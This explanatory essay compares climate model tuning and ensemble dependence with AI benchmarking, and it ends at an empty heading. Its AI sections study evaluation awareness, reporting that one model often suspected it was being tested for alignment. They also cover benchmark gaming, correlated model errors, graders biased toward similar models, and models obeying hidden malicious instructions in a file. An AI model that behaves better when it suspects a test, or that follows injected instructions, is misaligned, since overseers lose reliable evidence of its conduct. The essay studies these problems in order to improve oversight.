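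Physics leaves many numbers in a climate model's cloud formulas undetermined. One sets how fast ice crystals fall, and another how much a rising cloud mixes with the air around it. Observations give at best a plausible range for each, so modellers choose values that make the simulated climate realistic. *Tuning the climate of a global model* (Mauritsen, Stevens and colleagues, 2012) identifies eight groups of cloud settings that modellers often adjust in ECHAM, a German model of the atmosphere.

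The work goes roughly as follows, according to Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues (2017), in *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning*:

1. Modellers tune each formula separately, for example by comparing one column of the model's atmosphere with a much finer simulation of the same clouds.
2. They run the atmosphere over observed sea surface temperatures and adjust the cloud parameters until the planet takes in about as much energy as it gives off. They tune the ocean and land separately too.
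3. They join the parts together and check whether the temperature settles near the observed one. If it doesn't, they adjust the parameters again.

The energy balance matters so much because small errors in it can make a model much too hot or too cold. A change of 1 watt per square metre typically shifts a coupled model's global temperature by 0.5 to 1.5°C. Clouds cool the planet by about 20 watts per square metre, but this figure is uncertain by several watts. An error of 3 watts per square metre in a model's cloud cooling could make the model 1.5 to 4.5°C too hot or too cold.

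The fall speed of ice crystals is a convenient parameter for correcting this. If the crystals fall faster, the model has fewer ice clouds, so it absorbs more sunlight but also loses more heat to space. Modellers can adjust this speed, along with other parameters, until the absorbed sunlight and the lost heat are both close to the observed 240 watts per square metre.

A model can also reach energy balance because two errors cancel out. *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model* describes a version of the ICON model that had too little cloud and reached a reasonable balance only by absorbing too much sunlight and losing too much heat. To correct this by hand, the researchers varied 13 parameters and drew on about 300 simulations. Hourdin and colleagues call it overtuning when modellers get the right result for the wrong reasons. Such errors may no longer cancel out in a warmer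 climate.

### What centres tune to and what they disclose

In 2014 Hourdin and colleagues surveyed 23 modelling centres, and 22 said they adjusted parameters. The energy balance at the top of the atmosphere was a decisive target for 70% of the centres, and the global average temperature was decisive for 26%. The centres were divided over using twentieth-century warming as a target, with 35% rating it very important or decisive and 30% saying they would not consider it at all during development.

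Readers of CMIP results usually couldn't tell how each centre had tuned its model, because CMIP5 did not require centres to describe their tuning. Hourdin and colleagues suggest that modellers left it out because they saw tuning as tinkering that didn't belong in a scientific paper, or because they feared giving arguments to people who dispute climate projections. They asked centres to publish their tuning targets for CMIP6, say whether they had used the twentieth-century trend in tuning, and report any parameter they had pushed to its limit.

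Modellers from six American centres then described how they tune their models, in *Practice and philosophy of climate model tuning across six US modeling centers* (Schmidt, Bader and colleagues, 2017). They warned that without this information, readers may mistake a fit to known data for a successful prediction, or the reverse.

Even here, a reviewer had to ask twice for plain answers. The draft said the US Department of Energy's team "monitored" climate sensitivity, and the reviewer asked whether the team rejected models with the wrong value. In their *Response to Second Review*, Schmidt and colleagues added that the team had not yet found a value unacceptable, and would examine the model more closely if it did.

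The reviewer also asked why the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL), a US government centre, had kept the ratio of forcing to sensitivity in its new model close to that in the old one. The answer was that the old model had reproduced past warming reasonably well. GFDL had therefore used the temperature record indirectly, though without much success. The new model showed less warming than was observed, whereas the old one had shown more.

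### A model tuned to match past warming

The clearest case of tuning to the temperature record comes from the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg. In late 2013, after correcting programming errors in the ECHAM model, its modellers found that the climate sensitivity had doubled to about 7°C. The previous version, at 3.5°C, had already simulated more warming than was observed over the twentieth century. *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model to Improve the Match* (Mauritsen and Roeckner, 2020) describes how the team then tuned the model to match the temperature record.

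The modellers did not want to restore the errors. They could have offset some of the warming with more cooling from aerosols, fine particles that mostly reflect sunlight, but they had no plans to add the necessary processes to the model. They decided to lower the model's sensitivity to about 3°C and discussed rejecting anything above 4°C.

Measuring sensitivity with the full model took weeks or months, so they used a version of Robert Cess's experiment. They ran the atmosphere twice for ten simulated years, once over observed sea temperatures and once with the seas 4 degrees warmer. From this they calculated *a*, the extra energy the planet sheds per degree of warming, and scaled the known sensitivity of the old model:

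new sensitivity ≈ old sensitivity × (old a / new a)

In the corrected model, *a* was about half its old value, which gave 3.5 × 2 = 7°C. Both runs finished overnight, so the team could check the effect of each change the next morning.

The most effective change was to make shallow clouds mix more with the surrounding air. In the 7-degree version, low clouds over tropical seas disappeared quickly as the climate warmed, which let in more sunlight and caused more warming. With stronger mixing, the clouds occupied a deeper layer of air, and increases in cloud higher up roughly offset the losses near the surface.

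This change did not make other parts of the simulation worse, but it was not enough. Sensitivity rose again to nearly 5°C as the team tuned other features, and further changes to the clouds meant compromising on Arctic sea ice and rainfall over tropical land. The finished model had a sensitivity of about 2.8°C. On average, 100 simulations with it followed the observed warming very closely. Mauritsen and Roeckner estimate that a model with a sensitivity of 7°C would have warmed about 0.5°C too much.

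### Why the match is weak evidence

A match with past warming supports a climate model only if an unsound model would probably have failed to match. Suppose that, without tuning to the temperature record, 90% of sound models and 30% of unsound ones would match it. If a model is initially as likely to be sound as unsound, a match raises the chance that it is sound to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. If developers instead tune every model to the record, and 95% of both kinds then match it, a match leaves that chance at 50%.

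Tuning can't produce every match, though. Using a simple climate model, Mauritsen and Roeckner tried to offset a sensitivity of 7°C by increasing the peak aerosol cooling from 0.65 to about 1.5 watts per square metre. The total warming came out about right, but the simulated planet was too cold from the 1960s to the early 2000s. So the timing of the warming can still be evidence against a model whose developers have tuned the total. Mauritsen and Roeckner say that matching the record may be a necessary test of a model used for projections, but not a sufficient one.

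Climate scientists disagree about how common such tuning is. RealClimate (2016), a blog by climate scientists, discusses an article in which the modeller Isaac Held said, "It's fair to say all models have tuned it." It was unclear whether he meant the temperature trend or other twentieth-century data. RealClimate replied that the CMIP5 models' warming over the century ranged from 0.25 to 1.17°C, which is far too wide for precise tuning.

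An earlier study found that models with high sensitivity tended to have a weaker total forcing, as if modellers had offset one with the other. Schmidt and colleagues report correlations between sensitivity and aerosol forcing of only 0.24 in CMIP3 and 0.19 in CMIP5, which they consider too low to show general tuning. Some centres clearly use the record, but the evidence doesn't show that all of them fit it precisely.

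Bjorn Stevens's charge that "gaming the diagnostics" might explain some of the apparent progress in models is harder to assess. He names no model as an example in his comment on the history by Durack and colleagues. The German case, from the institute he directs, shows how tuning can produce a better score, but calling it "gaming" would be unfair, since the team published its target and method. A good test would be to compare how much new models have improved on measurements that nobody tuned to with how much they have improved on measurements that many centres tuned to.

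Ranking models would give centres more reason to tune for the score. *How to judge a model beauty contest?*, an essay on the blog Metamodel, warns that developers will respond if assessors judge models mainly by one measure of warming. Schmidt and colleagues also point out that weighting models by their performance on a measure only some centres tuned for will shift the average towards the tuned models, which may not have better physics.

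### Four ways an AI score can mislead

People often treat the next four problems as one, but they have different causes and need different remedies.

| Problem | Definition | Closest case in climate modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The model's training data include test questions or answers | An AI climate model trains on years used to test it |
| Training aimed at a benchmark | The developer trains the model for the kind of task in a test | A centre tunes to a popular metric |
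| Selective submission | The developer tests several versions and publishes the best score | A centre submits whichever version best fits the record |
| Evaluation awareness | The model recognises that it is, or may be, being tested | None |

Contamination can happen by accident, because developers train models on vast amounts of text from the internet. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real faults in public software, so the original fixes are public too. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

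These two faults make each other worse. If a test rejects a correct solution because it differs from the original, a model that has memorized the original has an advantage over one that works out its own solution. Even with perfect tests, contamination can raise a score considerably. A model that can solve 60% of unfamiliar problems and has memorized the answers to 20% of the benchmark would have an expected score of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 68%.

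Developers can also train for a test without seeing its questions. Chatbot Arena is a website where people type a request, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

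Some of this gain may be real, since a model that learns what Arena's users want could also please other people. But a customer who wants a model to check contracts can't assume it improved at that too. Access to the data was also unequal. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about 20% of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received about 30%.

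A developer can raise its score by submitting selectively, even if it doesn't train for the test. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 in one month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. The researchers also submitted their own private versions to measure the effect.

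Luck alone can raise the winning version's score. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and chance gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best of the 27 will on average score about 20 points above its true level. With three versions, the gain is about 8 points. Retesting the winner on new votes would remove this gain. But a version that won because it suited Arena's voters better would keep its lead in the retest, even if it was no better at anything else.

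Evaluation awareness is a problem with how a model behaves during the test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

This finding makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of what the model would do elsewhere, though it does not by itself show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. Suppose testers see no failures in 1,000 independent runs, which would normally put the failure rate below about 0.3%. If they trust only the 4% of runs in which the model showed no sign of suspecting a test, they have 40 runs left, and the bound rises to about 7%. Even those 40 may not be representative, since a model can suspect a test without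 saying so.

### Which defences carry over

Climate modellers and AI testers use similar defences against misleading scores.

| Defence | In climate modelling | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Observations that modellers did not use | Questions that developers have not seen |
| Declared targets | A list of the observations a centre tuned to | A list of the benchmarks a developer trained for and the versions it tested |
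| No known answer | A sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide | The change in behaviour when testers alter one condition |
| Refreshed tests | New years of observations | New questions in each round |

Held-out tests should work better for AI than for climate models, because AI testers can write thousands of questions that no developer has seen. Climate modellers have only one past to test against, and they all know roughly how much it warmed. Even if a team leaves the temperature record out of its tuning, the record may still influence its choice between two formulas. Hourdin and colleagues suggest running models under the conditions of much earlier climates, such as the last ice age, but evidence about those climates is indirect.

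Testers can also use held-out questions to detect contamination. Suppose they write 1,000 questions, publish a random half and keep the rest secret. A model trained after publication scores 68% on the public half and 60% on the secret half. The standard error of the difference is √(0.68 × 0.32/500 + 0.60 × 0.40/500), or about 3 points, so an 8-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The split must be random because otherwise the secret questions might be harder.

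Keeping questions secret does less to stop developers from training for a particular kind of test. Chatbot Arena's users write new requests every day, yet *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can overfit to the formats and subjects popular there. A shared evaluation would therefore need to vary the kinds of task as well as the questions.

Questions also stop being secret if developers record them during a test, so testers need to replace them. Climate scientists get one new year of observations each year, while AI testers can write new questions for every round. But a new set may be easier or harder than the last, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better model. Testers can check whether the difficulty changed by giving the new questions to some older models, if developers still make those models available.

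AI developers could easily declare their targets, as climate modellers do, but their declarations would be harder to trust because a developer could lose sales by admitting that it trained for a popular benchmark. Test organisers can at least disclose what they know. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions each company can test at once, perhaps to three. This would remove most of the advantage of selective submission on a test with secret questions, but on a public benchmark a developer can try any number of versions on its own computers before submitting one.

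Experiments with no known answer protect against tuning less than they seem to, because modellers still expect a certain result. Modellers have no measured result to tune to when they quadruple carbon dioxide, but the German team expected a sensitivity of about 3°C and tuned its model to reach it, using another idealised experiment with warmed seas. Similarly, if testers measure how much more often an AI model breaks a rule when offered a reward, there is no answer to memorise, but every developer knows that a small increase will look better than a large one.

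*How to judge a model beauty contest?* suggests setting minimum standards on several measures instead of ranking models. A developer whose model met the standards would have little reason to train it further for the test. Minimum standards would suit an AI safety test, though a developer whose model fell just short would have a strong reason to train for it.

None of these defences deals with evaluation awareness, because a model can recognise even a new, secret question as a test. Organisers could publish how often each model's output mentioned that it might be in a test, so that readers can weigh good scores accordingly. They could also compare test results with records of ordinary use, where developers and users allow it. If a model breaks rules more often in ordinary use than in tests, the tests understate the risk, whether the cause is evaluation awareness or unrealistic tasks.

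## What agreement among related models shows

Climate models can agree for reasons other than being right, such as having been tuned to the same temperature record. So when 20 models all show a region getting drier, their agreement may be a weaker reason to believe it than most people think.

Agreement among models is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose five models each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and "yes" and "no" start out equally likely. One model's "yes" raises the odds that "yes" is correct to 4 to 1. Five "yes" answers raise the odds to 4⁵, or 1,024, to 1 if the models' errors are independent, but only to 4 to 1 if the models are copies of one another.

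### The effective number of models

Real models are neither independent nor copies. Let *n* models have errors with the same variance σ², and let the errors of every pair have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the sum of the errors is nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ². Dividing by n² gives the error variance of the models' average:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of *k* independent models would have an error variance of σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of models, the number of independent models that would carry as much information:

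k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation of errors | 5 models | 10 models | 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the correlation r between models' errors is 0.5, ten models are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more cannot raise that number above 1/r, or 2. Finding one model with different errors can therefore help more than adding dozens with similar errors.

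Measuring *r* is difficult because a climate model's error is the difference between its output and the observations, and the observed weather of any period is partly chance. Suppose two models and the observations each vary by chance with variance *v*. Each model's error then has variance 2*v*, half of which comes from the observations. Because both errors share that half, they have a correlation of 0.5 even if the models have nothing in common. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019), in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, report that two research teams proposed 0.5, not zero, as the value to expect from independent models. Analysts can mostly avoid the problem by comparing averages over long periods, in which the chance variation largely cancels out.

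### Family trees of climate models

Climate modellers share code, staff and ideas, and one way to trace this sharing is to look for similarities in their models' output. Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, measured how temperature or rainfall varied over space and time in each model's control run. They then used hierarchical clustering, which joins the two most similar models, then the next most similar models or groups, until all of them are on one tree. Models from the same institution ended up close together, as did successive versions of one model and models that shared an atmospheric component.

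*Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there* (Knutti, Masson and Gettelman, 2013) found that the CMIP5 models matched observations better than older models did, but that most were strongly tied to their predecessors. A result that appears in both CMIP3 and CMIP5 has therefore not passed two independent tests.

Researchers can also trace where a model's code came from. Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, used publications and modelling centres' websites to work out the ancestry of 167 models, 114 of which had taken part in CMIP. They focused on atmospheric code and sorted the models into 14 families, though Kuma (2023) later counted 12 main families.

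Three families supplied about 70% of the model configurations in CMIP6, up from about half in CMIP3. They descend from an American community model, the European weather centre's model and a model from Britain's Hadley Centre. The American code is public and the European code is widely licensed, so many centres have built on them. Models with private code have few descendants outside their own centre. A family's share of CMIP therefore partly reflects how easily other centres could get its code, which is little indication of whether its physics is right.

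Kuma and colleagues tried to correct for this by giving the oldest ancestor in each model family equal weight, then dividing that weight among its descendants, branch by branch. In a simple average, CMIP6 models had a climate sensitivity 0.47°C higher than CMIP5 models. With the new weights, the gap fell to 0.06°C. The published version seems to have found a smaller effect. According to a summary by the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024), the weights lowered the CMIP6 average by about 0.25°C and hardly changed the CMIP5 average, which would close about half the gap.

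The same weights also widened the gap between the two generations in how strongly carbon dioxide disturbs the energy balance, so they did not bring the generations closer together on every measure.

Models with shared ancestry don't always produce similar results. All six CMIP6 models in the Hadley family had above-average sensitivity, but the sensitivities of the 17 models in the American family and the 14 in the European family were spread widely around the average. Centres tune shared code differently and combine it with different ocean and land-surface models. Shared ancestry is therefore a reason to suspect that two models have the same fault, but finding out whether they do requires examining their output.

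### Counting 24 models as eight, or as three

In *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, Pennell and Reichler (2010) estimated the effective number for 24 CMIP3 models. They mapped each model's errors in 35 quantities, such as rainfall, wind and sea surface temperature, for 1979 to 1999. All the models shared some errors, so Pennell and Reichler removed the part of each map that matched the average error of all the models. They then measured how similar the remaining errors were.

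The 24 models were equivalent to about 7.5 independent models by one method and about 9 by another. Twelve models carried about three quarters of the information in all 24. Another model would have added only 1 to 1.5%, compared with 4.2% if the models had been independent.

When Pennell and Reichler left the common error in, one of the methods gave only three or four effective models. That lower figure is more relevant for inferring truth from agreement, because an error common to all the models would make them agree on something false.

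Closely related models account for little of this similarity. Nine pairs of models had significantly similar errors, and in every pair the models came from the same centre or shared code. But removing six of these models raised the effective number of remaining models by less than 10%. Most of the similarity must have come from something broader, perhaps the coarse grids and similar cloud formulas that nearly all centres used.

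The effective number of models also depends on how it is defined. Pennell and Reichler's lower estimate comes from a measure of how many distinct error patterns the models have. If every pair of models has the same correlation r, this measure gives n/(1 + (n − 1)r²). Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 then count as 3.1, instead of the 1.8 that the formula gives with r in place of r². The estimates ranged from about 3 to 15 depending on the climate quantity, so a set of models can be fairly diverse on rainfall and much less so on temperature high in the atmosphere.

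### Weighting by skill and similarity

If some models are poor and others are near-duplicates, an average that counts them all equally seems wrong. A widely used formula, which the climate scientist Reto Knutti and colleagues published in 2017, gives each model this weight:

w = exp(−D²/σ_D²) / (1 + Σ exp(−S²/σ_S²))

*D* is the model's distance from observations, *S* is its distance from another model, and the sum covers all the other models. Analysts choose σ_D and σ_S, which set how far a model must be from observations, or from another model, to count as different. The top of the fraction is close to 1 for an accurate model and close to 0 for a poor one. Each near-duplicate adds almost 1 to the bottom, so two copies each get about half the weight one would get alone.

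In this invented example, Models A and B are identical and Model C is very different from both. In the last column, A and B match the observations exactly, while C is less accurate, with D equal to σ_D.

| | Climate sensitivity | Equal weights | Discount for duplicates | Discount and skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5°C | 33% | 25% | 36.5% |
| Model B | 5°C | 33% | 25% | 36.5% |
| Model C | 3°C | 33% | 50% | 27% |
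| Average | | 4.3°C | 4.0°C | 4.5°C |

The discount lowers the average and the reward for skill raises it again, so the result depends on how the analyst balances the two.

Favoring models that perform well may not improve projections. Reifen and Toumi (2009), in *Climate projections*, found no evidence that any subset of models predicted significantly better than the whole set. Abramowitz and colleagues describe research in which choosing models only by performance, without accounting for their similarity, sometimes gave a less accurate average than choosing them at random, because good models are often related.

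The discount for similarity can give accurate models too little weight. Two independent teams that both simulate the climate well will produce similar output, and the formula will discount it as if one had copied the other. Kuma and colleagues raise a related objection to weighting by code. A centre may have built on another's model because it was the best available, and discounting both would then disregard that good judgement.

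Analysts can test weights by treating one model as if it were the Earth. They weight the other models by how well they match its simulated past, then check whether the weighted average predicts its simulated future. They have to exclude its close relatives first, or the test will be too easy. In one experiment, choosing models by their average temperature improved projections for the twenty-first century, but choosing them by temperature trend did not. A weighting that passes this test can still fail on the real Earth, because the model standing in for it may share errors with the others.

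### AI models that make the same mistakes

Researchers can measure correlation between AI models more directly, because many test questions have a known answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. They used stored answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, and from 349 models to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a website that hosts openly released models.

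| Source | Same wrong answer | Expected if models guessed at random |
|---|---|---|
| HELM | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

On Hugging Face, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture, or basic design, raised it by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

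Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, because question writers deliberately include tempting wrong answers, and people fall for the same ones too. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to the truth than others. Mistakes in the answer key could also make good models look more alike than they are, because models that choose the right answer would be counted as sharing an error. The figures therefore probably overstate how much the models' common origins matter.

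The measure also leaves out how often two models are wrong on the same questions. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of questions. When they agree, their shared answer is wrong 2% of the time if they pick among the wrong options at random, and 3.6% of the time if they pick the same wrong option on 60% of the questions both get wrong. If the same questions are hard for both, so that both are wrong on 12% of questions, that 3.6% rises to 9%. In this example, getting the same questions wrong raises the error rate more than picking the same wrong option does.

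Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that covers both kinds of similarity. It has the form:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. A simpler version of the measure counts two models as agreeing when both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

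Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable, and Kim and colleagues found the same. Both teams studied models that developers have since replaced, so the measurements are worth repeating on current ones.

AI graders also tend to favor models similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others to 8,707 questions without the answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One judge, from the Qwen family, passed 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% from a larger Llama model, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). An evaluation that only stops models from judging their own answers would still have some of this bias.

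Models can also give similar responses when there is no right answer. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett, cited by Kim and colleagues, found that different AI models' responses to creative tasks were much more alike than different people's. Asking five models for ideas may therefore yield less variety than asking five colleagues.

### Why AI models resemble one another

AI models from different developers are likely to be similar for at least three reasons. Developers train them on overlapping collections of text from the web, so every model can learn the same popular misconception. Developers also use similar architectures and training methods, and researchers move between companies. Finally, some developers train models on other models' outputs, which can pass on those models' mistakes.

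Neither study shows how much each cause contributes. Kim and colleagues could separate the effects of developer and architecture, but nobody outside the companies knows exactly what data most leading models share. Some of the similarity may also come from models improving. As they stop making mistakes on easy questions, more of their remaining errors are on questions that are difficult for everyone or have a faulty answer key.

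AI climate models trained on the same data can make the same errors. The AIMIP models shared one training dataset, and most of them underestimated the warming trend. Someone who had only the models' output might have taken their agreement as evidence of slower warming.

### Witnesses and products

The importance of correlation among models depends on what someone wants to learn from a shared evaluation. A doctor who asks five AI models whether two drugs are safe together is using the models to learn about the drugs. Correlated errors make the models' agreement weaker evidence, and the doctor would do better to consult a source that errs differently, such as a clinical trial.

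If testers ask how the five models behave, they are studying the models themselves. Suppose all five obey a malicious instruction hidden in a file. The failures are real whether or not they have a common cause, and similarity between the models makes the finding more serious. If each model fails on 2% of requests independently, all five fail on the same request about three times in a billion. If they share one flaw, all five fail on the same 2% of requests. The average failure rate is 2% in both cases, but with a shared flaw, a customer can't escape the problem by switching to another company's model.

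Kim and colleagues simulated this in hiring. They had 20 AI models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, and assumed that each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms had ranked people at random, every firm would have rejected only about 0.3% of applicants. When each firm used a randomly chosen AI model, every firm rejected about 20%. Some of these rejections may have been correct, because the applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. Even with different models, though, applicants had far fewer separate chances than the number of firms suggests.

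In another simulation, each firm could hire only one person. Applicants who found a job did best by their own preferences when every firm used the same model, because those the model ranked highly had more offers to choose from. Correlation between models can therefore harm people they all reject while helping those they all rank highly.

### What an archive could measure

Published scores can't show whether models fail on the same questions. Two models that each score 50% might fail on the same half of the questions or on opposite halves. Kim and colleagues could measure the correlation between models' errors only because the two leaderboards had kept each model's answer to each question, and they urge other leaderboards to track it. Goel and colleagues also want developers to release individual answers alongside scores.

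An archive of transcripts would extend this to agents and open-ended tasks, where models can share a bad plan or a false assumption as well as a wrong answer. It would need several runs of each model on each task, because a model that fails at random half the time will sometimes fail alongside another by coincidence. The record proposed earlier would also need a ninth field, for ancestry, in which developers would name the models they started from and any whose outputs they trained on. Climate scientists had to piece this information together from old papers, but outsiders can't do the same for most commercial AI models.

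The tests would have to be large and hard. If two models are both wrong on 50 questions and choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the standard error of that figure is about 7 percentage points. Reducing it to 2 points takes about 600 shared errors. If both models fail on 5% of the questions, testers will need 12,000 questions, and more as the models improve.

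## Workload and timing

Staff at the modelling centres ran most of the CMIP6 experiments. The work took up computers, storage and staff time that the centres also needed for their own research. In a shared evaluation, AI developers would have less to run but also much less time, because they replace their models every few months.

### What CMIP6 took from the centres

*The computational and energy cost of simulation and storage for climate science* (Acosta, Palomas and colleagues, 2024) compiles figures from 14 modelling institutions, most of them European. The table shows four groups that reported both computing and staff time.

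| Group | Useful simulated years | Core hours (millions) | Computing at €0.02 per core hour | Staff time (person-months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNRM-CERFACS, France | 47,000 | 365 | €7.3 million | 450 |
| IPSL, France | 75,000 | 320 | €6.4 million | 200 |
| NorESM, Norway | 23,096 | 80 | €1.6 million | 150 |
| EC-Earth, a European consortium | 28,105 | 46 | €0.9 million | 115 |

A core hour is one processor core working for an hour. The costs are rough, particularly for older machines, because they are based on a representative price that CMIP used in June 2026. The staff time covers running the simulations but not building the model. At CNRM-CERFACS, it equalled nearly 38 people working for a year.

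A useful year is one that produced data of scientific value. IPSL simulated 165,000 years to get its 75,000, because a model has to run for a long time before its climate settles, and because the modellers discarded some runs. (The abstract by Acosta and colleagues gives 40,000 simulated years for the whole of CMIP6. That must be far too low, since the groups' own totals add up to more than 230,000.)

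The compulsory experiments account for very little of this computing. The coupled runs in CMIP7's DECK total at least 1,022 simulated years. IPSL's CMIP6 model needed about 1,900 core hours per simulated year, so it could complete them in about 1.9 million core hours, less than 1% of what IPSL used for CMIP6. Britain's UKESM1 would need more, about 16 million core hours, which would cost roughly €330,000. Most of the computing must therefore have gone into preparing the models, repeating runs and doing the optional experiments.

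Climate runs are slow as well as expensive. A model has to finish one simulated year before it can start the next, so a centre can't speed up a 300-year run by splitting the years among 300 computers. UKESM1 averaged 3.6 simulated years a day on the Met Office's machine, so a 300-year run would take about 83 days.

Centres also share their supercomputers with other users and have to wait their turn. The low-resolution version of NorESM2 could simulate 13.8 years a day while running, but averaged only 3.0 with delays included. At that average, a 1,000-year simulation would take 330 days instead of 72. This was the worst case, and half the institutions lost less than 20% of their speed. Some institutions counted only queuing time, while others included breakdowns, so the figures aren't fully comparable.

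Eight institutions also estimated their carbon emissions, which totalled 1,692 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The Met Office accounted for more than half, and another British group reported zero because it buys its electricity on a green tariff.

### Complaints from participants

*CMIP6 Community Survey Outcomes* (O'Rourke, 2022) reports that late forcing data was the most common complaint in a survey of 318 people after CMIP6, and that 45% of respondents were dissatisfied with the delay. Centres can't start an experiment without its inputs, so when the inputs are late and the deadline stays the same, they have to make up the time.

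Respondents also said that the number of experiments and the work of converting output to the standard format burdened the centres. Centres found the model documentation so complicated that many never completed it, and few people used what they wrote. Yet only 14% of respondents were dissatisfied with CMIP6's size, and some proposed new experiments. The survey included people who analyse the output as well as people who produce it, so dissatisfaction at the centres may be higher than 14%.

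It is harder to measure how much other research CMIP displaced. An anonymous referee of the history by Durack and colleagues wrote that the pressure to deliver can leave teams too little time to improve their models between phases, and can discourage them from taking risks.

Germany's preparations for CMIP7 are an example. CAP7 (2025), a report from the project that runs the German contribution, says that a new land model called QUINCY was not ready when the team had to freeze the code of its climate model. The team decided to use an older land model for some experiments and QUINCY for the rest, which meant running part of the DECK twice. It also moved computing planned for 2027 into 2026, and expected to work at the limit of its computer allocation all year. For 2026 it requested 27 petabytes of tape storage, more than twice the 10.4 petabytes that the Met Office reported for CMIP6. (A petabyte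 is a million gigabytes.)

### The case for taking routine work away from researchers

Bjorn Stevens, who has questioned the value of CMIP's evaluation software, objects more broadly to the project making researchers provide an operational service. The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *Coordinating climate modeling to stimulate climate science*, which summarises a commentary he published in 2024, describes CMIP as an estimated $3 billion "quasi operational use of a research infrastructure". An operational service produces the same kind of information on a regular schedule, as a weather office does. Stevens argues that researchers who have to provide one do it less well than a dedicated organisation would, and have less freedom to do original work.

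The summary gives no breakdown of the $3 billion, but computer time can be only a small part of it. The nine groups for which Acosta and colleagues give totals used about 1.6 billion core hours, worth a little over €30 million at CMIP's price. If all 49 groups in CMIP6 had used as much on average, the total would be about €170 million. The $3 billion presumably includes the salaries of model developers. Many countries would pay for much of their work even without CMIP, so ending CMIP would save far less than $3 billion.

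In his comment on the history by Durack and colleagues, Stevens also wrote that researchers had learned most of what they could from CMIP by CMIP3, and that CMIP5 mainly confirmed it. He considers updated scenarios valuable but sees no need to produce them through a research project with an unpredictable timetable. He noted that climate services in Africa still rely on CMIP5 data.

Ben Santer, who studies human influence on the climate and reviewed the same history, gave a reason to value the later phases more highly. For CMIP5 and CMIP6, some centres ran one model many times from different starting states, which made it much easier to separate the effect of human activity from natural variation. His example shows that the extra runs were scientifically useful, but not that researchers had to produce them themselves.

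Other scientists share Stevens's view about routine work. Jakob, Gettelman and Pitman (2023), in *The need to operationalize climate modelling*, argue that climate models should become operational because people around the world now base decisions on them. Gavin Schmidt (2024), in *Operationalizing Climate Science*, makes the narrower proposal of updating the forcing data every year. The historical runs in CMIP6 stop in 2014, which made it harder to explain the unusual temperatures of 2023 and 2024. Two widely used reconstructions of past weather took their solar data from CMIP5. For the years after 2008, these data are predictions made around 2004, and they are now about half a solar cycle out of step with the Sun.

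CMIP's organisers accept part of the criticism. Dunne and colleagues reply that no modelling centre, country or international body yet has the models and infrastructure to provide a sustained service. That is a good reason not to stop CMIP now, but it doesn't answer Stevens's argument that governments should build such a service. Governments have less reason to pay for one while researchers keep doing the work. Another obstacle, Schmidt suggests, is that funding agencies dislike the word "operational" because it sounds like an open-ended commitment; CMIP's organisers say "sustained" instead.

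### What CMIP7 changed

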